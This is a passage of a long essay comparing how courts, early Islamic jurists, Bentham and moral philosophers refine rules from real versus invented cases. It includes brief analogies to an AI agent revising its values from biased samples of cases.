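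An obvious objection is that a real case also teaches the judge something. Schauer replies that the examples in the psychological experiments were informative too, and people still made worse judgments. But most of those experiments asked people to estimate a frequency or an amount, which is quite different from writing a legal rule. *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, Rachlinski's response to Schauer, describes an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon that comes closer. They asked people to judge a libel claim over messages on an internet bulletin board. Part of the question was whether such a board resembles a newspaper, which the law protects more strongly. Participants who read that the defendant had a good character favoured him, and they also changed their view of the comparison to fit that verdict, even though his character had no bearing on it.

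Schauer's most interesting legal example is another free-speech case, *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama official sued the newspaper over a civil-rights advertisement that contained factual errors. The Supreme Court ruled that a public official can win a libel case only by proving that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Court had never examined libel law in any detail, and the first case that led it to do so involved a powerful official using the courts against his critics and a jury eager to punish northern agitators. Schauer doubts that the same justices would have written such a protective rule if someone had simply asked them for one about libel and public figures. He notes that no other country adopted the rule in the next forty years.

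Schauer does not claim that the rule in *Sullivan* is wrong, so the example proves only so much. The facts may have misled the justices, or may have alerted them to a danger they would have underrated in the abstract, that officials could sue newspapers into silence. *Kumho Tire v Carmichael* (1999) is a clearer example of possible distortion. An expert witness blamed a tyre's failure on a manufacturing or design defect, although its owner had driven it until it was bald and had repaired it badly several times. The Court then wrote a rule about expert evidence suited to screening out bogus experts, without knowing how common they were. Schauer admits that his own cases may be unrepresentative, and he offers them only as evidence that the distortion can happen.

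### Which disputes reach a court

Even a judge who corrected for vividness would still see an unrepresentative sample of disputes. People rarely pay for a trial and an appeal unless both sides think they might win. George Priest and Benjamin Klein built an economic model of this selection effect in 1984, and Schauer uses it to question the idea that courts gradually correct their mistakes. In its 2003 term, the Supreme Court gave full opinions in 83 of the 7,781 cases presented to it.

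Appealed cases can be a very misleading sample. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 9,900 of 10,000 disputes, and people appeal 30% of the wrong results but only 0.1% of the right ones. The appeal court then sees about 30 failures and 10 successes. The rule is right 99% of the time but appears to be wrong three times out of four, so the judges may add exceptions it doesn't need.

Selection can also protect a bad rule. If the rule is wrong but clear, the side it harms will expect to lose and settle, so the court never gets the case that might have changed its mind. Both effects can operate at once, because judges see disputes at the edge of a rule and very few from its centre, so they may adjust the edge for decades without examining the centre.

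### What judges can do about it

Emily Sherwin, another legal scholar, accepts most of this but thinks Schauer underrates two ordinary habits of judges. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, she points out that judges search earlier decisions for precedents and analogies before they make a rule. A judge who is tempted to rewrite a rule because of one hard case will then usually find at least one case in which the rule worked well. One or two such examples may be enough to keep the judge from focusing too much on the current dispute. Sherwin thinks this search gives a judge a wider view than either the facts at hand or imagined hypotheticals.

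Sherwin adds that analogy keeps rules narrow, much as Levi described. A judge who extends a rule about minerals to a disputed cave is unlikely to work out a general theory of which property rules do the most good.

Sherwin has no data, and her remedy needs a stock of earlier decisions, which the justices in *Sullivan* mostly lacked on libel. Her remedy also depends on judges not examining it too closely. A judge who sees that following a precedent would be a mistake, even after counting the value of stable law, has no rational reason to follow it. Sherwin therefore thinks the practice of following precedent survives through habit and training, and that sustained criticism can weaken it. That is a serious problem for an agent designed to reflect on its own methods, because it might reason itself out of the habit that keeps its revisions small.

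Another reply is that hard cases make bad law. The saying goes back at least to the 1830s, and one of the judges in *Winterbottom v Wright* used it when he rejected the injured coach driver's claim. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani, 2021) turns it into a formal model. In the model, a court wants both the right result in the present case and the right rule for future ones. These aims can conflict when a case involves a special hardship, meaning a striking fact that the legal rule cannot take into account.

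Suppose the best speed limit for a road is 50, and the court cannot write an exception for emergencies. A driver has broken the limit while rushing a dying child to hospital. The court can spare her only by raising the limit to the speed she was driving. If that was 52, the change would do little harm and the court may well make it. If it was 80, the court will probably convict her, but if it does raise the limit, the new rule will be much worse. So in Shahshahani's model, cases close to the legal line are more likely to produce bad law, but the law they produce is less bad. The court is more tempted to change the rule when the case is important to the public. When there is no special hardship, neither the case's public importance nor how close it is to the line affects the quality of the rule.

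Ordinary cases do no damage in the model, which narrows Schauer's claim considerably. But Shahshahani assumes a benevolent and knowledgeable court, whereas Schauer argues that judges misjudge what future cases will be like. The model also suggests a remedy, which is to let a court relieve the hardship without changing the general rule, as courts of equity traditionally could. The court then has less reason to bend the rule.

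Further review offers another safeguard. In 2014, a federal appeals panel stretched copyright law to help an actress who had received death threats. She had thought she was appearing in an adventure film, but the producers dubbed her lines to insult the prophet Muhammad. A larger panel of the same court reversed the decision the following year.

### The ban on advisory opinions

American federal courts may not make law from hypothetical cases. Article III of the Constitution gives them power over "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court reads this as forbidding advisory opinions, which are rulings on legal questions that don't arise from a real dispute. If Congress wants a federal court to decide whether a planned law would be constitutional, it has to pass the law and wait for someone to sue.

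One traditional reason for courts to decide only real disputes is that such disputes inform judges. In *Baker v Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court said that concreteness "sharpens the presentation of issues", and twenty years later it said that a concrete setting helps judges appreciate the consequences of a decision. Felix Frankfurter, then a law professor and later a justice, warned in 1924 that answering abstract questions would lead to "sterile conclusions". Other reasons concern authority, since an unelected court that answers any question it likes takes over some of the legislature's work.

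Schauer's argument counts against only the first reason. If live disputes mislead judges as often as they inform them, judges might reasonably answer more questions in advance, but the objection about authority remains. Massachusetts and Michigan let their governors and legislatures ask the state's highest court for advisory opinions, and Germany's constitutional court can rule on a law without a live dispute. One could test his view by comparing these courts' rulings with those of American federal courts.

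The ban restricts what federal judges may decide, but they can still consider hypothetical cases. At oral argument, they regularly ask lawyers how a proposed rule would apply to such cases. Blasi speculates that invented cases could even counteract the influence of the dispute at hand by giving the judge something else vivid to think about. For example, a judge who feels sorry for the plaintiff can imagine an equally sympathetic defendant.

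### Two biased samples

An AI that refines its values from real cases would have a selection problem much like a court's. Suppose an assistant keeps users' secrets. People harmed by its silence may complain, but people whose secrets it kept without incident have no reason to write in. Its record would then overrepresent cases in which secrecy did harm, and it might conclude that secrecy usually does harm.

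The assistant could invent cases to fill the gap, but then its sample would depend on whoever invents them. Shahshahani modeled lawyers who choose cases in order to change the law. A lawyer with modest power to choose improves the law compared with a random selection of cases, even if her aims are extreme, because the cases she avoids as bad for her cause tend to be ones that would distort the law generally. But a lawyer with extreme aims and enough power to wait for the perfect case makes the law worse than it would be without her. The model doesn't cover hypotheticals, but an agent that invents its own test cases resembles this second lawyer, except that it doesn't even have to wait. Whether that is harmful depends on what the agent already wants to prove.

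Schauer suspects that unrepresentative cases distort judgment more when they are real than when they are imagined, because real parties and facts are more striking. He presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. Even if he is right, a stronger distortion need not make rules simpler, since the tinkering he describes adds exceptions to them.

Rachlinski reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about courts. He thinks they are remarkably good at finding simple rules, because they see the same problem in many settings and can do little except award money or forbid particular acts. American courts have sorted the countless ways products hurt people into three kinds: manufacturing mistakes, bad designs and missing warnings. They traditionally divided people injured on someone else's land into customers and similar invited visitors, people who merely had permission to be there, trespassers,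 and trespassing children.

He argues that legislatures are more likely to fit a complicated law to one notorious event. After chemical waste leaked into homes at Love Canal, in New York State, Congress passed a national clean-up law that suited the neighbourhood but was wasteful for many remote or undeveloped sites. He compares this to overfitting in statistics, where a formula matches the data it came from so closely that it predicts new data badly.

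His account fits the product cases better than the building disputes, where courts kept reviving idiosyncratic exceptions for 35 years. The simple rules he admires are also far from extreme. For example, a court that sorts visitors into four groups preserves distinctions that a single principle would erase.

Invented cases probably favour simple principles when their author is trying to illustrate one. Holmes left out everything that might have complicated his principle. Similarly, an agent that already suspects the answer is "prevent the most harm" will tend to vary the amount of harm and leave out details such as an old friendship or an earlier promise. A real case includes such details whether or not the agent's theory accounts for them. But when the author is looking for counterexamples, invented cases can count against simple principles, as the false cry of fire does against a literal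 reading of "no law". An agent could assign the search for counterexamples to a separate critic that has no stake in its current theory.

Schauer advises courts to decide early cases narrowly, or without giving reasons, and to postpone the general rule until they have seen several examples. An agent could likewise act on a case when it arises but wait for more cases before revising its values. Schauer warns that waiting would not remove the bias completely, since whoever makes the rule may still interpret every later case in light of the first.

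## Jurists who refused hypothetical questions: early Islamic law and the Mudawwana

According to Muslim tradition, some early jurists refused to say anything about a case until it had happened, a stricter practice than the delay Schauer recommended. Other jurists, especially in Iraq, constantly invented cases and taught from them. The two camps openly criticized each other in the eighth and ninth centuries. The Mudawwana came out of this dispute. It is a large book of legal questions and answers that became the main teaching text of the Maliki school of law in North Africa and Spain. Many of its questions came from Iraq, and the man who answered them tried to say what his dead teacher, Malik ibn Anas of Medina, would have ruled.

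### "Has this happened?"

Zayd ibn Thabit was a companion of the Prophet Muhammad and a legal authority in Medina. Hadith Unlocked's *suyuti:339-41b*, an entry in an online library of early Muslim reports, describes how he handled questions. He first asked whether the thing had happened. If it had, he told people what he knew and thought about it; otherwise, he told them to leave it until it happened. American federal courts are similarly barred from giving advisory opinions, but Zayd imposed his limit on himself.

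Muslim scholars judge such a report by its chain of transmitters, and this chain has a gap. It goes back to al-Zuhri, a scholar who died in 742. He introduces the story with "it has reached us" and doesn't name anyone who heard it from Zayd. The ninth-century collector al-Darimi recorded the story in a collection that contains many other early warnings against answering too many questions, especially hypothetical ones.

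Historians disagree about how far to trust such reports. Joseph Schacht, whose work shaped the field for decades, was very sceptical. In *The Iraqians* (1950), he called the conventional picture of the early schools in Iraq and western Arabia "thoroughly fictitious". He was writing about the schools in general, not about Zayd's saying, and later historians have disputed parts of his account. Hanif (2020), in *The Questions of Abū Hanīfa*, takes a middle position on the biographies of early jurists. He expects them to contain exaggerations and fabrications, and relies only on themes that recur across many of them. By that standard, the report about Zayd is poor evidence of what he did in the seventh century, but better evidence that later Muslims admired the refusal and wanted a companion of the Prophet to have practised it.

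### The Iraqi art of the question

Abu Hanifa, who died in 767, taught law in the Iraqi town of Kufa. According to Hanif, perhaps no Iraqi scholar drew more criticism for his questions. Critics objected that he dealt with too many and that some were hypothetical and had no practical use. The two complaints were connected, because a jurist who answers many questions needs a theory of the law, and jurists built their theories mainly by working through hypotheticals. Opponents nicknamed such people after their habitual "what if". In a popular saying, Abu Hanifa replies that one prepares for trouble before it comes, but nobody can be sure he said it.

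In one story, Abu Hanifa used an invented case to test his student Abu Yusuf, who had left to start his own teaching circle. He sent a man to ask Abu Yusuf about a bleacher who agrees to bleach a garment for one dirham, denies having it when the customer returns, and later hands it over, bleached. Does he deserve his wage? Abu Yusuf said yes, and the man told him he was wrong. He then said no, and the man told him he was wrong again. Abu Yusuf went back to his teacher, who explained that the answer depends on when the bleacher did the work. He earned the dirham if he bleached the garment for its owner before deciding to keep it, but not if he bleached it for himself afterwards.

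The question leaves out the fact that decides the answer, and a student who tries to answer it discovers that the fact matters. Later judges distinguish a precedent in the same way, except that the lost garment here was hypothetical.

Hypotheticals could also expose a contradiction in someone's views, which is one reason a person might refuse to answer them. In another story, Abu Yusuf asked a judge about a slave with two owners, one of whom frees him. The judge said the act had no effect, since it would harm the other owner. Abu Yusuf then asked what would happen if the other owner freed him too, and the judge said that this act was valid. Abu Yusuf replied that if the first act had no effect, the slave still belonged to both men when the second owner freed him, so the second act should have failed as well. The judge had no answer.

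If the biographies are right, Abu Hanifa's circle refined its doctrine from the armchair, but slowly and as a group. Members reportedly debated a question for three days before recording a conclusion, and waited for one colleague, a practising judge, to contribute. One member later gave up this work for a life of worship. When al-Shaybani, a younger scholar of the circle, brought him questions, he answered those that al-Shaybani needed for his own religious practice. At the others he smiled and said, "We have matters that occupy us."

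### Asad's journey

Asad ibn al-Furat, a North African born in 759, carried the Iraqi questions to Malik's followers. *Asad ibn al-Furat ibn Sinan*, a translated medieval biography, tells the story largely in his own words. As a young man he went to Medina to study with Malik. Ibn al-Qasim, one of Malik's Egyptian pupils, and some others had Asad question Malik, evidently because they wanted the answers too. Whenever Malik answered, they told Asad to follow up with "If such-and-such happens". One day Malik lost patience and said that this was a chain, the daughter of a little chain, and that if Asad wanted that sort of thing he should go to Iraq.

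Asad went to Iraq and studied with al-Shaybani, who taught him privately at night. After Malik died in 795, Asad regretted having left him and travelled to Egypt to look for Malik's pupils. He brought the Iraqi books and wanted the questions in them answered according to Malik's teaching.

Ibn Wahb, the first pupil Asad approached, would pass on only what he had heard. Another, Ashhab, gave his own opinions, and he and Asad quarrelled. Ibn al-Qasim agreed to try. He gave Malik's ruling when he remembered one, and said "I imagine", "I suppose" or "I think" when he was unsure. Sometimes he recalled that Malik had ruled on a similar question, and sometimes he reasoned for himself from what Malik had said. By one account, Asad prepared the Iraqi questions at night by analogy with Malik's words, and in the morning he and Ibn al-Qasim argued until one of them gave way.

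Ibn al-Qasim also gave Asad a written record of what he had heard from Malik, and told him to drop any answer that contradicted the record. Ibn al-Qasim could therefore extend Malik's teaching to any invented case, but he could not use his reasoning about such cases to overturn a ruling Malik had given.

Asad took the book, the Asadiyya, home to Kairouan, in what is now Tunisia. It made him a leading scholar there, but some people complained that he had brought them "I imagine" and "I think" and left out the traditions of the early Muslims. He answered that those traditions had also begun as somebody's opinions. Sahnun, a younger scholar from Kairouan, then took the text back to Ibn al-Qasim, who had dictated much of it from memory. Ibn al-Qasim corrected it and wrote to Asad, asking him to correct his own copy to match. Asad refused, apparently out of pride, after a friend warned that agreeing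 would lower his standing. Sahnun arranged the corrected version in chapters and added reports from early authorities and disagreements among Malik's leading pupils. His version became the Mudawwana, and readers forgot the Asadiyya.

Parts of the story are uncertain. The biography itself includes a claim that an Egyptian called al-Ahdab wrote down Ibn al-Qasim's answers. The historian Norman Calder argued that several early law books, including the Mudawwana, reached their final form up to a century after their supposed authors, although other scholars have contested his dates. But Hanif compared the Mudawwana with the Asl, al-Shaybani's collection of questions, and found parallels that fit the story of Asad putting the Asl's questions to Ibn al-Qasim.

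### Two questions about leather socks

Hanif made this comparison on a narrow subject, the leather socks that Muslims may keep on during the ritual washing before prayer. A person who puts them on while ritually clean can later wipe a wet hand over them instead of washing the feet. Malik held that someone who takes the socks off after wiping them must wash the feet immediately or repeat the whole washing.

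Someone might wear two pairs, one over the other, wipe the outer pair and then pull it off, exposing leather instead of skin. The Mudawwana requires that person to wipe the inner pair immediately, or else take it off and wash the feet. This keeps Malik's demand for immediate action and adapts it to a layer he had not mentioned in his rule.

Jurists of other schools reasoned from their own premises. Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founder of another school, told the wearer to take off everything and repeat the washing. Al-Shafi'i, the founder of a third, did not allow wiping over a second pair, so he considered a different case, in which the inner pair has holes. He held that a sock with holes does not count as a sock for this purpose, so the wearer has only one real pair, the outer one, and may wipe it.

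The second example is about a woman with continual abnormal bleeding. According to the Asl, her state of purity lasts only for the time of a single prayer. The Iraqis also limited wiping over socks to a day and a night for people at home and three days and nights for travellers. They asked which limit applies to her when the two conflict, and answered that the shorter one does. She may wipe during the time of that prayer, and then she has to take off the socks and wash her feet.

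The Mudawwana answers the same invented case with a simpler rule. It allows the woman to wipe, without the extra condition that the case had led jurists in Kufa to add. Malik had set no time limit on wiping, so the conflict did not arise. Hanif thinks Malik's followers included the question mainly to reject the Iraqi refinement.

### Where the detail came from

Hanif's counts support only part of the claim that hypotheticals made Maliki law more detailed because each answer had to fit an earlier authority. In the works he surveyed, the Prophet's companions had addressed three main questions about the socks, the next generation added five, and jurists active between about 738 and 855 added fourteen. Hanif finds that Abu Hanifa contributed to all but one of these later questions and is usually the earliest jurist known to have addressed them.

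The later questions reflect no social, economic or political change, and many deal with situations that earlier Muslims must have met, such as the time limit running out. New events therefore do not explain the increase. Jurists found the missing distinctions by asking about them, whereas judges in the product cases kept learning from new accidents which facts their rule had left out.

Inventing cases added detail, but loyalty to Malik appears to have limited how much of it his followers accepted. The Asl contains 50 questions on the socks and al-Shafi'i's main law book 34. The Mudawwana, whose answers had to follow Malik, has only 16. It contains few questions that are not in the Asl, and it omits the more theoretical ones, such as whether water left in a person's beard after washing can be used to wipe the socks. The study covers a single small topic, and Hanif calls it exploratory, so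 other chapters of the law might show a different pattern.

The Mudawwana records disagreement with Malik as well as deference to him. If someone wipes only the top or only the bottom of the sock, Malik considers the wiping invalid and Ibn al-Qasim considers it valid.

### Opinion, analogy and system

Koçinkağ argues in *An Evaluation of Asad b. al-Furāt's al-Asadiyya* that Malik's law had largely centred on transmitted reports until Asad's Kufan questions turned it towards reasoned opinion. The Mudawwana includes reports alongside its opinions, and these brought it closer to the style Malikis were used to.

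Gledhill (2014), in *The Development of Systematic Thought in Early Mālikī Jurisprudence, 8th-9th Centuries A.D*, disagrees about the starting point. He thinks Malik decided questions largely by his own sense of what was right, even when this contradicted reports he himself passed on. Afterwards Malik might point out that one ruling resembled another, but he did not think a ruling had to follow from other rulings to be valid. Gledhill argues that Malik opposed the Iraqi use of analogy because it would have restricted this freedom. Ibn al-Qasim also disliked the Iraqi use of analogy.

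The Iraqi method derives a new rule from the closest existing one. Gledhill illustrates it with a buyer who wants wheat on condition that the seller grinds it into flour. An existing rule forbids buying sesame seed on condition that the seller presses it for oil, because nobody knows how the oil will turn out. The same uncertainty affects the flour, so the jurist forbids the wheat sale too. Jurists can then base another analogy on the new rule.

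In Gledhill's account, Asad and Sahnun arranged Malik's rulings on an Iraqi plan that encouraged this kind of reasoning, although the rulings had not come from it and were sometimes hard to reconcile with it. He suggests that Sahnun compromised, looking for consistency where he could and deferring to Malik's discretion elsewhere. By the eleventh century, the Malikis had fully accepted the analogical method that Malik had rejected. Other historians, including Umar Abd-Allah and Yasin Dutton, hold that Malik's law was systematic from the beginning. Gledhill replies that they have interpreted Malik as much later Malikis did.

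If Gledhill is right, the invented questions helped systematize the law, but this differs from value systematization in Ngo's sense. Jurists used analogy to connect hundreds of rulings to similar ones, without reducing them to special cases of one broad principle. Jurists' loyalty to their school also protected old rulings, and would have protected mistaken ones equally well. When a report about the Prophet seemed to contradict a ruling, they could usually save the ruling by arguing that the report had been superseded by another or had a weak chain of transmitters.

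Gledhill writes that classical Muslim jurists accepted questions about both actual and hypothetical situations. When they weighed one existing rule against another, they considered whether each came from the school's founder or from a later follower. He does not mention them asking whether the case behind a rule had ever happened, so the founder's authority could also protect a guess about a hypothetical case.

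## Moral conclusions reached without new cases: Bentham's essay and the trolley problem

Ibn al-Qasim had to defer to Malik's rulings, but Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer who founded utilitarianism, accepted no such limit. He judged every law by the principle of utility, which counts the pleasure and pain of everyone affected. In about 1785 he applied it to the law against sex between men, which governments across Europe took for granted. England then hanged men for it, and Bentham could find no good reason to punish them at all.

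Bentham was anxious about expressing this view and never published the essay himself. It appeared as Bentham (1978), *Offences Against One's Self*. Its editor, Louis Crompton, calls it the first known argument for homosexual law reform in England.

### Bentham's reasoning

Bentham began by looking for harm. The act causes the partners no pain, he wrote, because both are willing. If one is unwilling, it is a different offence, a kind of rape. The consensual act gives nobody else cause for fear, since it involves only people who choose it. Others might follow the example, but they would be doing something equally harmless.

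He then tested the reasons that other writers had given. Montesquieu thought the practice weakened men. Bentham knew of no physiological argument for this, so he turned to history and noted that the Greeks and Romans, who practised it widely, were famous for their strength and courage. Voltaire thought the human race would die out if the practice became general. Bentham replied that if failing to reproduce deserved burning, monks ought to be roasted over a slow fire. He also argued that population depends on the food supply, and that less than a hundredth of men's sexual activity would be enough to maintain the population.

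He took more seriously the objection that women would lose husbands. A lawmaker should give women's interests as much attention as men's, he wrote, "and not a whit more". He reasoned that only women who would otherwise have married could lose out, and he expected them to be few, because men would still want children and a lifelong companion. He also checked travellers' reports from Tahiti, where people had sex with little restraint, and found no sign that men there neglected women for each other.

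Public disgust was harder to dismiss, because Bentham's own principle required him to count it. He admitted that people who loathed the practice felt real pain at the thought of it and real pleasure when somebody suffered for it. A strict calculation could therefore favour hanging if enough people enjoyed it. Bentham answered that this disgust rested on prejudice, so argument could reduce it. He also warned that if a wish to punish were reason enough, "one should never know where to stop", and Protestants could not object when the Spanish burned Moors. These are good answers, but they rely on predictions about how people and governments would behave. Someone who made different predictions could have applied the same principle and supported hanging.

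Bentham got little help from his feelings. He called the taste "preposterous" and wrote that he had tormented himself for years looking for a reason to treat it so severely. He would probably have found one if he had trusted his strongest reactions over the principle.

The essay also contains mistakes that the principle could not prevent. Like physicians of his day, Bentham believed that masturbation ruined people's health, so he ranked it the most harmful practice he discussed. He still opposed punishing it, because nobody could detect it. Much of his ancient evidence concerned men and boys, and he did not ask whether a boy's willingness was enough.

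### The wait until 1967

The Sexual Offences Act of 1967 legalized sex in private between two men aged 21 or over in England and Wales. LibriVox, a library of free audiobooks, mentions the act in its notes on Bentham's essay, but it dates the essay's first publication to 1931, which conflicts with Crompton's claim. Whichever publication date is right, Bentham had reached his conclusion more than 180 years before the law changed, by reasoning from one simple principle. His essay is a strong example of someone refining their values by reasoning alone, well before public institutions changed.

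It is less clear that Bentham did the courts' work better than they did. Parliament had made the offence a crime by statute, so English judges could not abolish it the way Cardozo replaced the old liability rule. Parliament also made the eventual change. And one success, chosen because later generations agree with it, is weak evidence of how often such reasoning succeeds.

Bentham also saw why real cases would have taught judges so little about the law against sex between men. When both partners are willing, the act leaves no physical evidence, so anyone who has been alone with a man can accuse him of it. Robbers in England extorted money by threatening to make this accusation. Bentham suspected that most of these robberies never became known, because a victim who went to court risked his reputation even if he was innocent. The people who could have shown judges the harm this law caused therefore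 had strong reasons to stay out of court. An agent that waits for complaints will likewise miss harms that are dangerous to report.

In his pamphlet *Truth versus Ashhurst*, Bentham made a separate complaint about judge-made law. He wrote that to break a dog of a habit, you "wait till he does it, and then beat him for it", and that judges make law for people in the same way. When Buick sold the car in *MacPherson*, for example, no New York court had stated the general duty that Cardozo later used to hold the company liable. Buick's lawyers could at most have guessed from the scaffold and coffee urn cases where the law was going.

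A legislator who works from invented cases can announce a rule before anyone breaks it. A court can also avoid the unfairness of judging past conduct by a new rule if it applies the rule only to future conduct, but then MacPherson would not have benefited from the better rule his case produced.

### The surgeon and the trolley

Bentham dismissed invented cases that only multiplied distinctions. He mocked the Jesuit writer Sanchez for debating one imagined sexual act after another, and claimed that people who consulted the principle of utility would never raise such questions. In the twentieth century, philosophers invented cases that posed serious problems for that principle.

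In 1967, the British philosopher Philippa Foot described a case in which the driver of a runaway tram can save five people on the track ahead only by steering onto another track, where the tram will kill one person. Most people think it is permissible for him to steer onto the other track. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, later replaced the driver with a bystander who can pull a switch.

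In the transplant case, a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients who would otherwise die. Kamm (2024) begins by contrasting this case with the trolley case. In both, one person dies instead of five, so maximizing welfare seems to recommend both killings. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not kill the healthy person, and the case has become a standard objection to utilitarianism. But the rule "never kill an innocent person" also does badly, because it forbids the bystander to pull the switch.

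Foot's explanation was that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. The tram driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few as possible. The surgeon has a choice between killing one person and letting five die. But the bystander has the same choice, and many people who condemn the surgeon think the bystander may pull the switch. Keeping both verdicts requires a more complicated principle, and philosophers have spent decades proposing candidates.

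In a 2008 paper, Thomson gave up one of the verdicts and concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley. The distinction between killing and letting die then covers all three cases, without an exception for bystanders. Kamm tries to revive the problem and defends one of Thomson's earlier views.

Thomson's change of mind closely resembles the landlord's armchair assistant discarding its 60 awkward verdicts. No real railway incident prompted her to change her mind. Her final principle is simpler than the ones she had been looking for, but it limits what people may do for the greater good, which makes it the opposite of Bentham's. Reflecting on invented cases can therefore simplify a person's principles without making that person a utilitarian.

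### Are the cases too strange to trust?

A utilitarian can reply that no real surgeon could be sure of saving all five patients or of keeping the murder secret, and that people would stop going to hospitals where doctors did such things. The usual answer is that the case stipulates success and secrecy. Fried (2012), in *What does matter*, objects to this kind of stipulation and argues that philosophers should give up the trolley problem. She complains that discussion has concentrated almost entirely on cases where individual agents know exactly what each choice will cause, the victims are nearby and identifiable, and the decision happens only once.

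Most decisions that risk lives lack some or all of these features. Suppose a city lets its ambulances drive faster, expecting to save about five more patients a year and to kill about one more pedestrian. The numbers are the same as in the transplant case, but few people would call the city council murderers. Nobody knows who the pedestrian will be, or whether there will be one in any given year. A rule against killing one to save five, learned from the transplant case and applied without limit, would condemn the council's decision and much road-building too. An agent that studied only trolley cases could adopt such an extreme principle because the outcome was certain in every case it studied.

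Other critics worry about cases that could hardly happen. In 2011, the philosopher Jakob Elster wrote an article about how outlandish an imaginary case can be and still test a moral principle. One worry is that moral principles are supposed to guide people in this world, so it may not matter if they fail in some other world. Another is that people learned to make moral judgments in ordinary life, so their reactions to a bizarre case may be little better than guesses.

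Daniel Wilkenfeld objects that strange cases make a subject harder to describe simply. As MacIver (2021) explains in *How to use thought experiments*, Wilkenfeld thinks that understanding a subject means having a compact mental picture of it. The simplest description that covers 90% of cases will usually be simpler than one that also covers the strange ones. People who insist on including the strange cases therefore find it harder to reach a compact description, and may understand ordinary morality less well. Wilkenfeld regards this loss of simplicity as a drawback, but anyone afraid of simple, extreme principles might welcome it.

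Defenders reply that the value of an invented case depends on what it is used for. Stoner and Swartwood, answering another critic of the trolley method, point out that philosophers arguably use the best-known fanciful examples as counterexamples to particular beliefs. If somebody claims that it is always right to save the greater number, the surgeon case is relevant however rare such surgeons are. The case needs to be typical only if somebody wants to base a new principle on it.

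*How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) borrows the distinction between internal and external validity from social science. An experiment lacks internal validity if it does not measure what the researcher thinks it measures, and external validity if its result does not carry over to other settings. The transplant case would lack internal validity if readers condemned the surgeon because they expected him to be caught, despite the stipulation that he would not be. It would lack external validity if their verdict did not carry over to cases involving ambulances. According to the paper, imaginary cases can have both faults, but this is not a decisive reason to give them up.

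Real cases can help find such faults. Furman, in *What Use Are Real-World Cases for Philosophers?*, argues that thought experiments work by removing distracting details, and that people sometimes remove a relevant one by mistake, as Holmes did with the man in the theatre. She wants philosophers to use real cases alongside invented ones.

### Rawls's early rule against hypotheticals

John Rawls, who made reflective equilibrium famous, at first went much further than Furman. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he proposed to find moral principles by studying the verdicts of competent judges, meaning people of normal intelligence who are informed, reasonable and able to imagine other people's interests. He counted a verdict only if it settled an actual conflict of interests, and he excluded "all judgments on hypothetical cases". He also preferred cases that were not too difficult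 and were likely to arise in ordinary life, because people would have had a chance to think about them.

The judge could not gain personally from the verdict and had to investigate the facts, hear everyone concerned and feel certain of the verdict. Competent judges elsewhere had to agree on similar cases. The judge also could not reach the verdict by consciously applying a moral theory, because Rawls wanted to use the verdicts to test moral theories.

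The next step was to look for the simplest set of principles that would reproduce these verdicts. Although the verdicts came from real cases, Rawls allowed a principle to overturn some of them if the judges felt on reflection that the principle was right and the verdicts were wrong. Ideally, the judges would also find a factual mistake or a bias that explained the error.

Rawls allowed a principle to overturn a confident judgment, which matters a great deal for Bentham's subject. An eighteenth-century judge who sentenced a man to hang for sodomy was deciding an actual case, gained nothing from it, felt certain, and knew that judges elsewhere would do the same. Rawls might have disqualified him for lacking sympathy with the defendant or for ignoring his own prejudice. If not, the sentence would have counted as evidence about justice until someone found a principle strong enough to overturn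 it and explained the bias behind it. Bentham had already offered both the principle and the explanation.

Rawls did not keep entirely to actual cases himself. To illustrate his principles, he considered using an imaginary example but decided that established decisions would be better. He then discussed a real case, the Inquisition, but followed it with an imagined institution that punishes people for believing anything without evidence.

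By 1971, when Rawls set out reflective equilibrium in full, he had dropped the requirement that a case involve an actual conflict. In 1951 he had also relied on many judges so that their individual quirks would cancel out, but in 1971 he wrote that, for the purposes of his book, only the views of the author and the reader counted.

Rawls remained wary of counterexamples because they may prove only that a theory is wrong somewhere, and every theory probably is. He thought it mattered more how often a theory goes wrong, and how badly, which a large sample of ordinary cases might show but a single transplant case cannot. He ended up with two principles of justice, and gave the one protecting equal liberty strict priority over the other. He conceded that such a strict ordering seems to offend people's sense of moderation and is probably only an approximation.

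### One mouse or five

None of this shows whether people judge invented cases differently from real ones. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tried to find out with a trolley problem they could stage in a laboratory at Ghent University.

In one experiment, 192 students each entered a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one containing five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never actually delivered a shock. The researchers asked 83 other students from the same pool to read a description of the situation and say whether they would press the button.

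Of the students who faced real mice, 16% refused to press the button, compared with 34% of those who only imagined the mice. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = .017).

The students who only read about the mice were less willing to sacrifice one of them than the students who faced the real choice, so invented cases do not always push people towards maximizing welfare. More of the students who only read about the mice held to something like "do not harm an innocent animal", even though five others would suffer. The comparison is cleaner than any from the history of law, because both groups faced the same choice and differed mainly in whether it was real. But each student made a single decision and did not go on to revise a principle, so the experiment is evidence only about the verdicts that refinement starts from.

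The experiment has several weaknesses. The hypothetical result is based on about 28 refusals, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The students in the laboratory were on average 55% sure that no shock would come, so many of them faced something between a real case and an invented one. Most still felt very uncomfortable, and excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results. Mice may also be poor substitutes for people, although the students' empathy for animals did not predict what they chose.

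Bostyn and colleagues also concluded that hypothetical answers do not predict real behaviour. All the students had rated ten imaginary dilemmas on a five-point scale. Each extra point in favour of sacrificing the few multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the imagined version and by 1.35 in the real one, and only the first figure was statistically significant. But the two estimates are less than one standard error apart, so the data do not establish that the link was weaker for real mice. Timing may also have mattered. The students in the hypothetical group imagined the mice after rating the dilemmas and may have wanted to be consistent, while the others came to the laboratory a week or two later.

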